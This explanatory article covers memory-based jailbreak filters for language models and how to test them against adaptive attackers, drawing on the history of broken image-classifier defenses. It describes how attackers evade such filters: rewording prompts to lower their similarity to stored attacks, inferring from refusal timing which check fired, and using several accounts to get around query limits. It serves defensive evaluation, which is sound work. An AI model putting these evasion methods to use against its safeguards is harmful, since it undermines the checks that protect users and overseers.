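# Why filters that remember past attacks fail against adaptive attackers, and how to test them

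## How a filter that remembers past attacks works

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. People keep finding wordings that get around this training. Many of these wordings end up on forums and in public datasets, where other attackers find them and reuse them with small changes. A memory filter takes advantage of this reuse. It keeps a store of past jailbreaks, called the memory, and blocks any new prompt that is close enough to a stored one.

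*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class after seeing a handful of examples. This was a more modest aim than stopping every jailbreak, which no known defense could do at the time. Memory filters are the most direct way to do this, and research groups have published several versions. How well they hold up against an attacker who knows how they work is a separate question that is harder to test.

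The approach may work because jailbreaks come in families. Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024) observed in *RePD* that most jailbreaks have two parts, a harmful question and a template that hides it. Some templates wrap the question in other text, such as a role-play story or a string of odd characters. Others encode it by translating it into another language or writing it in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The same template can hide any number of questions, and the prompts made from it form an attack family. A filter that has stored one prompt from a family may recognize the others.

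### Embeddings and the matching rule

Memory filters usually compare prompts by their embeddings, because a word-by-word comparison would miss a copy in which the attacker had swapped a few synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate neural network, the embedding model, produces these lists and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) compares four embedding models whose lists run from 768 to 4,096 numbers. Two of them accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a filter built on either one has to cut or split longer prompts.

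The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. Each list of numbers is treated as an arrow, and the measure depends only on the angle between the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

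The basic rule follows. Write e(x) for the embedding of a new prompt x, a₁ to aₙ for the stored attacks, and τ for the similarity threshold. Then:

block x if the largest of cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ)) is greater than τ

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer applies this rule. The developer collects known attacks, embeds them with one model, chooses a threshold based on how many false alarms the service can tolerate, and adds new attacks as they appear. Vigil, an open-source security tool for language models, includes a store of this kind.

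A toy example with three-number embeddings shows the arithmetic. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the memory holds three attacks: a prompt that gives the model a persona with no rules, with embedding (3, 4, 0); a request hidden in a cipher, (0, 4, 3); and a false announcement that the model is now in "developer mode", (4, 0, 3). Two new prompts arrive. The first is harmless and asks the model to play a travel guide and plan a day in Rome, with embedding (2, 1, −2). The second is a reworded version of the developer-mode attack, with embedding (2, 1, 2).

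| New prompt | Persona attack | Cipher attack | Developer-mode attack | Highest | Decision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide (harmless) | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Reworded developer mode | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Block |

The last entry for the reworded attack, for example, is (2×4 + 1×0 + 2×3) / (3×5) = 14/15, or 0.93. The score is still high because the rewording changed the embedding only a little. The travel prompt scores 0.67 against the persona attack because both involve role-play. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter would block both the travel prompt and the reworded attack, and with a threshold of 0.95 it would let both through.

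### Five designs

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the basic rule. The system stores about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from three public datasets. It finds the three stored prompts most similar to the new one, computes a score from them, and refuses the new prompt if the match is close. Otherwise, a language-model agent compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak methods. This second check is meant to catch known strategies in unfamiliar words. If the prompt passes both checks, the target model answers, and the system compares the answer with about 900 stored responses that earlier jailbreaks drew from models.

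The travel guide in the toy example resembles a real case. When Chang's team tried the system on harmless prompts, it flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which matched a stored "jailbreak" asking for a travel plan. Another harmless prompt, about a debugging exercise for interns, matched a stored prompt that sets the model up as a coding mentor. In the excerpts that Chang and colleagues print, neither stored prompt looks like an attack. Both came from a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The system fills its memory from such collections automatically, so it also copies their labeling mistakes.

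Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, use numbers from inside a language model in place of an ordinary embedding. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into new lists of numbers, known as hidden states. Their system, MAAG (short for Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard, December 2025), takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Its memory has one part for attacks and one for harmless prompts. MAAG first looks for the layer at which stored attacks and stored harmless prompts have the lowest average cosine similarity, since that is where the two kinds are easiest to tell apart. For each new prompt it retrieves the most similar states of both kinds, averages the attack states into one reference list and the harmless states into another, and labels the prompt a jailbreak if

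cos(attack average, h(x)) > cos(harmless average, h(x))

where h(x) is the hidden state of the new prompt. This rule has no threshold. A prompt unlike anything in the memory still gets a label, from whichever average happens to lie slightly nearer. MAAG treats the label as provisional: one language model drafts a reply, and another checks whether the reply is safe and whether the label was right. The method also needs a model whose hidden states the developer can read, and Leng's team ran it on five open models.

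RePD, a system by Wang and colleagues, stores jailbreak templates and uses them to separate a prompt into template and question. When a prompt arrives, RePD retrieves the most similar template and fills it with a question from a second store. It then shows the language model this example jailbreak and the correct way to split it. The model has to split the user's prompt the same way and restate the bare question before answering. This is meant to make the model refuse a harmful question that it would have answered when it was disguised. A variant uses one model to split the prompt and another to answer it, which roughly doubles the running time.

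*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an "essence-driven" defense that tries to compare attacks by their method rather than their wording. A language model lists the tricks in each known jailbreak and condenses them into a sentence or so describing the attack's core idea. Prompts that claim to come from a chemist and from a security expert should yield much the same summary, because both hide the request behind a role. The memory stores embeddings of these summaries. The system summarizes each new prompt in the same way and retrieves up to five stored summaries whose similarity to the new one exceeds 0.5. It then gives them, with the original jailbreaks, to a language model that makes the final decision.

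When Xiang's team removed that last step and let the single closest match decide, as the basic rule does, the filter blocked 36% of harmless prompts, compared with about 2% for the full system. The harmless prompts were hard to classify, and many were deliberately written in the style of jailbreaks, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The result does show that a prompt can resemble an attack without harmful intent, and that a similarity score measures only the resemblance.

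Safety context retrieval, described in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), shows the model examples of refusals and leaves it to decide whether to refuse. Its memory starts with 50,000 pairs of a harmful request and a refusal. For every incoming prompt, the system retrieves a few pairs with similar requests, typically four, and places them in the model's context (the text the model reads before it replies) under an instruction to answer safely. It does the same for harmless prompts, which the model is still supposed to answer normally.

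RePD and safety context retrieval are memory filters only in a loose sense, since the language model itself refuses the request. But they also depend on finding the right entry in a store of past attacks, so they belong with the others.

### Classifiers trained on embeddings

A related kind of filter uses the same collection of jailbreaks, but only for training. The developer embeds the jailbreaks along with harmless prompts and trains a small classifier to tell the two apart. The filter then classifies a new prompt by which side of a boundary its embedding falls on, whereas a memory filter measures the embedding's distance to individual stored examples.

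Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA compared the two approaches on about 17,000 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On prompts held back from training, it flagged 0.9% of the harmless ones and missed 22% of the jailbreaks. A store that gave each prompt the label of its nearest neighbor flagged 3.1% of the harmless prompts and missed 12% of the jailbreaks. The classifier did better on the researchers' combined score, but a developer who minds missed attacks more than false alarms could reasonably prefer the store.

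Peng and colleagues also tested a simple classifier of this type and a hybrid that retrieves the five most similar known attacks and shows them to a guard model (a language model used only to judge prompts). A memory is easier to repair than a classifier because a developer can add or delete a single entry. Changing a classifier requires retraining it, and nobody can trace a given decision to one example.

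### How the memory grows

How well a memory filter works depends on its entries. Xiang and colleagues say that their system cannot defend against attacks whose core idea is missing from the store, and they recommend updating it in real time. Most of these systems therefore include a way to add new attacks, and a few add them automatically.

GuardrailAgent has the clearest update loop. Suppose a new kind of jailbreak resembles nothing in the memory. The input checks let it through, and the target model produces a harmful answer. The output check matches this answer to stored harmful responses and blocks it. Because the input checks missed the prompt, the system saves it as a candidate for the memory. After the update, the input checks find a similar prompt in the memory when the next attack from the same family arrives, and they block it before the model answers. In one experiment, Chang's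 team began with an empty memory, and detection on the input side rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

The loop learns only from attacks that some other check catches. A jailbreak that gets past the checks on both the input and the output never enters the memory, however often attackers use it. Peng's team explicitly rely on the same condition, assuming that someone can recognize a harmful answer afterwards, even if too late to stop it. Letting user traffic write to the memory is also risky, because attackers can send traffic too. As one precaution, MAAG holds new entries in a short-term memory that isn't used for matching, and promotes only those it classifies as new attacks or as high quality.

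A developer can also generate many examples from a single observed attack. Chen and colleagues apply a newly reported attack's method to a batch of harmful requests, have a well-defended model write the refusals, and add the resulting pairs to the store. They added 100 pairs for each new attack, though for two of the three attacks tested, 8 to 16 pairs were enough for the search to find the right entries nearly every time. Peng's team had a language model write 1,000 variants for each attack strategy.

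This is the main attraction of the approach. The alternative is to fine-tune the language model, that is, to continue its training on examples of the new attack. Chen's team point out that doing so for every new jailbreak is expensive, that it can make the model lose other abilities, and that a company with several models has to repeat the work for each. Adding entries to a memory avoids all of this, and one memory can serve many models, at least where it stores text or ordinary embeddings. (MAAG's hidden states belong to the particular model that produced them.)

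Memories are also easy to inspect, again except for hidden states. If a filter stores its memories as text, a developer can look up the entry that caused it to block a prompt, as Chang's team did with the Rome itinerary, and remove that entry if it is wrong. A hidden state is a list of numbers that nobody can read this way.

These filters take little time or money to update, but whether they are fast and cheap enough to run depends on the service. Although looking up a nearest neighbor takes little compute, most of the recent systems also call language models. GuardrailAgent's input check takes 6.8 seconds on average and costs about 0.6 cents per prompt, or 0.9 cents for a prompt that goes on to the output check. Leng's team reported that MAAG adds a delay of around ten seconds.

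### Attack success rate and false positive rate

A filter can fail by letting an attack through or by stopping a harmless user, and each failure has its own measure.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a working attack. A working attack must pass every filter and obtain the harmful help it asks for. Suppose a tester turns each of 100 harmful requests into one jailbreak prompt, and the filter blocks 90 of them. Of the ten that pass, the model refuses three, answers one with nonsense, and gives the requested help for six, so the attack success rate is 6%. Many papers instead report the filter's detection rate, which is 90% here. Subtracting that from 100% gives 10%, which overstates the attacker's success. If the attacker may try several prompts per request, the request counts as a success when any one of them works, so the success rate can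 rise even if the filter still blocks 90% of prompts.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks. For GuardrailAgent, Chang's team measured 1.6%, or 16 blocked prompts out of 1,000. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block 16,000 of them. If a system relies on the language model to refuse prompts, testers instead count the harmless prompts that the model refuses.

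The false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester picks. Wang's team used 200 one-sentence questions on everyday subjects, which hardly any filter would mistake for attacks, while Xiang's team chose harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The rates from the two tests are not comparable, and a low rate on easy prompts is weak evidence that a filter rarely blocks harmless prompts in general.

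Under the basic rule, raising the threshold can only shrink the set of blocked prompts, so the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and more attacks may get through. An attack success rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a filter that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero. This tradeoff need not hold when a language model makes the final decision. Xiang's team tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 and found both error rates lowest at 0.5, which could not happen under the basic rule. In their system, the threshold only controls which examples the judging model receives.

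### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. Designers of memory filters often use it for a defense that updates itself. One "A" in MAAG stands for "Adaptive" in this sense. Leng and colleagues also use it this way when they sort jailbreak detectors into "static" ones, which have fixed training data or rules, and "adaptive" ones, a group that contains only their own detector.

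Security testers use "adaptive" to describe an attacker who designs the attack after the defense is fully specified and uses knowledge of how it works. Against a memory filter, such an attacker might search for wordings that keep the harmful request intact but are less similar to every stored attack. Jaiswal and colleagues list this weakness among the limits of the method. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it warns of "detector-aware adaptive attacks" that move the signs of an attack into parts of the network that a detector does not monitor.

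Some papers use "adaptive" in both senses. Chang and colleagues present GuardrailAgent as an adaptive defense and later test it against "adaptive adversaries". Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows RePD's whole procedure, which is the testers' meaning, but they also classify four existing attack programs as "adaptive attack" because these generate their prompts automatically. An attack program that searches for prompts is adaptive in the testers' sense only if its search takes the defense into account.

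Unlike an adaptive attack, a static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without the defense in mind. MAAG's main experiments are static tests. Leng's team used six existing attack methods to generate prompts against the underlying language models, then measured how many of those prompts the guard detected. A test like this is still static even if the filter updates itself after every prompt.

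## What tests of image-classifier defenses established

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses since this became widely known in 2013. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers had quickly broken most of them. Some of the broken defenses were much like memory filters, because they learned what an attack looks like from a collection of past attacks.

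### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong answer. For pictures, the usual definition limits the size of the change. Write x for the original picture, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single number in the picture. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, and testers usually let the attacker change it by up to 8.

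Random changes of this size rarely fool a classifier. Projected gradient descent finds much better ones by repeating one step many times:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each number in the picture, showing whether raising that number slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then returns any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, α is 2 and ε is 8. If its gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so Proj returns it to 108.

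Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured what this does to an ordinary network. Twenty steps cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 2.6%. (Image researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of attacked pictures that still get the right label, so a low number is bad for the defender.)

An attacker facing a defense needs a loss that also reflects the chance of being caught. Choosing this loss is the hardest part of most adaptive attacks on images, and most of the failed tests described below went wrong at this step.

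### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers.

Two of the defenses, one by Grosse and colleagues and one by Gong and colleagues, closely resemble the classifiers trained on stored jailbreaks. The developer attacks an unprotected classifier many times, collects the resulting adversarial examples and trains a network to tell them from ordinary pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of new adversarial examples when the attacker ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack against the classifier and the detector together, treating "adversarial" as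 one more label to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, and on average it changed the pictures only about 10% more than when it targeted the classifier alone.

Keeping the trained detector secret hardly helped. In another experiment on Grosse's defense, the attacker trained a separate copy on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original detector 98% of the time.

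Some of the detectors had looked good only because their designers tested them against weak attacks. A detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple methods. Against a stronger attack that still didn't take the detector into account, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are nearly always black but which standard attacks happened to change. On color photographs, this difference between ordinary and adversarial images disappeared.

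The detector that resisted attack longest ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled loss, replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times larger than without the defense, but they were still invisible. A tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the defense partly withstood a fully informed attacker.

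### Misleading gradients in 2018

A year later, more designers were testing against strong gradient attacks, and many of their defenses seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that were meant to withstand a white-box attacker, who can see the inside of the system. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which are useless for guiding an attack, so attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Under attack, the six had an accuracy of 9% or less when used on their own.

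Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The network kept 50% accuracy under an attack that Buckman's team had built for this encoding. Athalye's team ran images through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp, which cut accuracy to 0%.

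Other defenses altered each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one alteration may be wrong for the next, so the attacker has to average gradients over many alterations. Xie and colleagues resized and padded pictures at random, and they had dismissed an attack over a larger set of alterations as computationally impossible. Athalye's team carried out such an attack by sampling alterations at each step, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

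### What held up

The two defenses that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the stronger version. Its goal is to find network settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

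The inner part, the attack, searches for the change to a picture that most hurts the current network's performance. The outer part then trains the network to do better on the changed picture. These steps alternate, so the network always trains on attacks optimized against its latest version. Stored attacks can't serve this purpose because each was made against an earlier system.

The method works only if the inner attack comes close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks produced different altered pictures with very similar losses and no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks would do little better, though it can't rule out a rare altered picture with a higher loss.

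Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it much further. The other surviving defense, by Na and colleagues, made its strong attacks in advance against an earlier network and used only weak one-step attacks in later training. Its accuracy fell to about 15% at half the usual limit on image changes, while Mądry's approach kept over 70% at that limit. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the stored attacks.

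Defenses have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack, a standard set of four automatic attacks. The best model kept 75.3% accuracy, and the average was 53.4%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

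Adding a second defense can undo some of the robustness gained from the first. Buckman's team combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under their own attack. Under the attack by Athalye's team, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst-case inputs.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

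These results changed how researchers tested their defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then examined thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the developers of almost all of them had tested them with adaptive attacks.

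The thirteen defenses were chosen to cover different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many published defenses fail. "Circumvented" can also mean anything from an accuracy of zero to a substantial drop from the published figure. But twelve of the thirteen groups that designed the defenses replied, and all twelve accepted that the attacks worked.

A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without checking whether it suited the new one. Because such an attack was adapted to the earlier defense, it may be little better than a static test of the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers, including some of their own, encouraged this mistake by describing only the attack that finally worked and not the steps that led to it.

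### A detector and its borrowed attack

The detector that Roth and colleagues proposed in *The Odds are Odd* shows how this happens. A classifier scores each class and picks the highest-scoring one. Roth's team noticed that small random noise tends to push an attacked picture's scores back toward its true class but has little effect on an ordinary picture's scores. Their detector adds noise many times, measures the average drop in the winning class's lead over each other class, and flags the picture if any of these drops exceeds a threshold.

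The detector caught 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones when the attacker ignored it. Roth and colleagues also tested an informed attacker. They reasoned that, since the detector uses random noise, the attacker should look for changes that still work under noise. Carlini and Wagner had used the same approach in 2017 against the detector with random parts switched off. Roth's team averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture at each step. They also tried attacking through the detector's own calculation, but that worked less well. Against the averaging attack, the detector still caught 71.4% of attacked pictures, with 4.5% false positives. A second component was meant to recover the true labels, and accuracy on the attacked pictures was 56.0%.

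Tramèr's team found the flaw by writing the detector's measurement as a difference:

drop = (lead without noise) − (average lead with noise)

An attacker has to keep this difference small. An example with invented numbers and a threshold of 2 shows why the usual attacks fail to.

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | No |
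| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.5 | −3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Projected gradient descent averaged over noise | 40 | 36 | 4 | Yes |
| Attack that copies an ordinary photograph's scores | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |

Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the wrong class ends up with an abnormally large lead over the others. An attack that stops at the smallest successful change leaves the wrong class with so small a lead that a little noise is enough to restore the original label. Averaging over noise during the attack makes the wrong label more stable, but it doesn't reduce the abnormally large lead that projected gradient descent produces.

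Tramèr's team got past the detector by changing the attacker's objective. They picked an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked picture until its scores matched the photograph's as closely as possible. The classifier gave the wrong label every time, and the detector caught 17% of the pictures. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. When the team also averaged the score-matching objective over noise, detection fell to 0%. Under Roth's basic correction rule, a picture that the detector doesn't flag keeps the classifier's label, so accuracy on attacked pictures also falls to zero.

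Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. They then trained a new detector on examples of the attack that had just succeeded, as the maintainer of a memory filter would. It caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. When they attacked the new detector directly, its detection rate fell to 1.7%. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%, so it would have flagged attacked pictures less often than ordinary ones. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that class scores can't separate the two kinds of picture. Their result covers only detectors that rely on those scores, but it shows that learning from each new attack doesn't guarantee progress against the next one.

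### How the successful attacks were built

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, but Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found the same few principles useful. The most general is to keep the attack simple, because every added part can fail and hide the reason for the failure. Hu and colleagues had tested their detector with an attack that combined four goals in one loss. Tramèr's team instead made an adversarial example that the classifier labeled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original picture for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

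An attack should also account for the whole defense, including its randomness. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. The designers restarted their attack several times, but each step used the gradient for just one random deletion. Averaging the gradients from 40 random deletions at each step made the attack much stronger.

Often only one or two parts of a complicated defense matter, and the attacker can concentrate on those. A defense by Verma and Swami ended with the function log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Removing this function was enough to break the defense.

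A higher score on an attack's objective must always mean a better attack. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class and accepted a picture if the detector for its predicted class accepted it. Their own attack also tried to raise the scores of detectors for other wrong classes, which wasted part of the allowed change to the picture. Tramèr's team chose one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier toward it and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result.

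Finally, an attacker with a good objective may still need a different optimizer. Xiao and colleagues designed a network called k-Winners-Take-All whose output jumps unpredictably when the picture changes slightly, so the gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr's team instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture and followed that slope.

The table gives the accuracy under attack for three of these defenses.

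| Defense | Under the designers' attack | Under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Yin's detectors with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Yin's detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

The figures for Yin's detectors are at a 5% false positive rate. Both combinations with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also advise designers who use adversarial training to train against a strong adaptive attack.

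### The testing rules and what they assumed

By 2019, researchers had drawn a fairly stable set of testing rules from these failures, and Carlini and colleagues collected them in a checklist. Most of the rules also depended on a property that images happen to have.

| Rule | What made it workable for images |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker may do, and make a claim that a test could refute | Testers can measure the change to a picture, and a small enough change leaves the correct label the same |
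| Assume the attacker knows the defense, and attack all of it at once | Testers can compute or approximate gradients through the whole system, and the attacker can set every pixel directly |
| Start from a strong attack, adapt it and run it until more steps stop helping | An automatic attack exists that is cheap to repeat and gets close to the worst case |
| Choose an objective that tracks success | A computer can tell whether the attack worked by comparing two labels |
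| Try several different attacks, and count a picture as broken if any of them works | Each attempt is cheap enough to run on thousands of pictures |
| Report detections together with false positives, on more than one dataset | Large collections of ordinary, correctly labeled pictures are available |
| Publish the code and the trained model | Nothing specific to images |

The limit on the size of the change matters most. It gives the attacker a precise task and lets testers compare results. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it matches real threats poorly and doesn't suit every field. Someone disguising malware, for instance, can change the file as much as they like as long as the program still works. Even for pictures, a small change can alter the correct label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments that put the ceiling for robust accuracy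 on CIFAR-10 near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people.

Attackers could use gradients because a picture is a list of numbers that they can nudge up or down. When a defense blocked the gradients, Athalye's team could often approximate them, because many defenses only cleaned up the picture and returned something close to the original. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers may not have such direct control over inputs in other fields, such as language modeling.

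The assumption that an automatic attack is enough was the least secure of these, even for images. AutoAttack's designers had tried it on four of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr's team broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed attack will ever be enough, because someone can always build a weak defense that stops that particular attack. Projected gradient descent was still a very good starting point, and a tester could adapt it to a new defense by changing the loss.

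It is an open question whether testers of jailbreak filters have anything comparable, and whether the other assumptions carry over to text. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that the field's problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than they were for small changes to images.

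## Stating what the filter claims and what the attacker knows

Testers of image defenses could limit the attacker with one number, the largest allowed change to a picture. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because the attacker may write any prompt. Before testing a memory filter, someone therefore has to spell out what the developer claims and which attackers the claim covers. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, "Our filter stops jailbreaks" is easy to refute if it means every jailbreak, since a single success disproves it, but impossible to refute if the developer can dismiss any success as an attack outside the filter's purpose.

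### Three claims and their evidence

A developer may be claiming that a memory filter blocks exact repeats of stored attacks, variants of them, or new attacks designed to evade it. Published results often don't distinguish between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

The claim about repeats is the easiest to check. Under the basic rule, a repeated prompt has a cosine similarity of 1 with its stored copy, so the filter blocks it at any threshold below 1. The tester only has to replay the stored prompts to confirm that the software works. MAAG may miss a repeat because it averages several stored attacks before comparing. A perfect score is weak evidence that a filter can do anything else, since a plain list of forbidden texts would score just as well.

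For variants, the tester needs new prompts from the stored attack families and should report results for each family, because an overall detection rate can hide differences between them. GuardrailAgent's memory included prompts made by PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak in response to the target's replies. In the static tests by Chang and colleagues, the system's overall detection rate was 93% to 94%. It caught every prompt made from two well-known role-play templates, but only 70% to 77% of new PAIR prompts, depending on the target model. Chang's team explain that prompts from a fixed template differ little in meaning, while PAIR's rewriting produces much more variety.

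Only an adaptive attack can test the claim that a filter stops someone who designs attacks against it. One reliable attack refutes the claim, while failed attacks support it only to the extent that the attackers made a serious effort. Athalye and colleagues add that if the developer changes the defense after the test, the attacker must adapt to the new version. Carlini's team considers it an "absolute bare-minimum" for a defense to stop an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study to show that some detectors failed even then, and later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly.

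An attack success rate from one of these tests can't be compared with a rate from another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, says more generally that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model.

### What the attacker may know

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe what an attacker knows. Athalye's team found that researchers used them for slightly different threat models, so it preferred to list the attacker's knowledge explicitly. With a memory filter the labels are also ambiguous, because the attacker faces both a language model and a filter, and may be able to read every weight of the model while knowing nothing about the filter's memory. Chang and colleagues assume an adversary with "full black-box or white-box access to the target LLM", which does not specify what the adversary knows about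 GuardrailAgent.

The matching rule determines what the attacker has to minimize. Under the basic rule, the attacker has to minimize the new attack's similarity to the single nearest stored attack. GuardrailAgent adds a second check by a language model, which may still catch an attack that only lowers the similarity score.

That score depends on the embedding model and the contents of the memory. An attacker who has both can compute it as often as needed without sending the service any prompts. An attacker who also has the threshold has a complete copy of the filter. The threshold is the least valuable of the three, because an attacker who doesn't know it can push the score as low as possible. The attacker can also learn the threshold by querying the service, as a later section explains.

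An attacker may be able to tell from a refusal which component fired. A prompt that the filter blocked needs a different disguise, while one that the language model refused has already passed the filter. Giving both refusals the same wording may not hide the difference. GuardrailAgent's output check takes an average of 3.6 seconds on top of its input check, so the delay alone gives a strong hint. Some systems also reveal numerical scores, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see these scores from those who see only the final output. In one of its own tests, Chang's team used the filter's similarity score to decide when to stop rewording a prompt, which is far more feedback than an ordinary user would get.

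A threat model can limit the number of queries if the provider enforces that limit. The tester then also has to state how many accounts the attacker may open, since a limit of 100 prompts per account allows 1,000 prompts from ten accounts.

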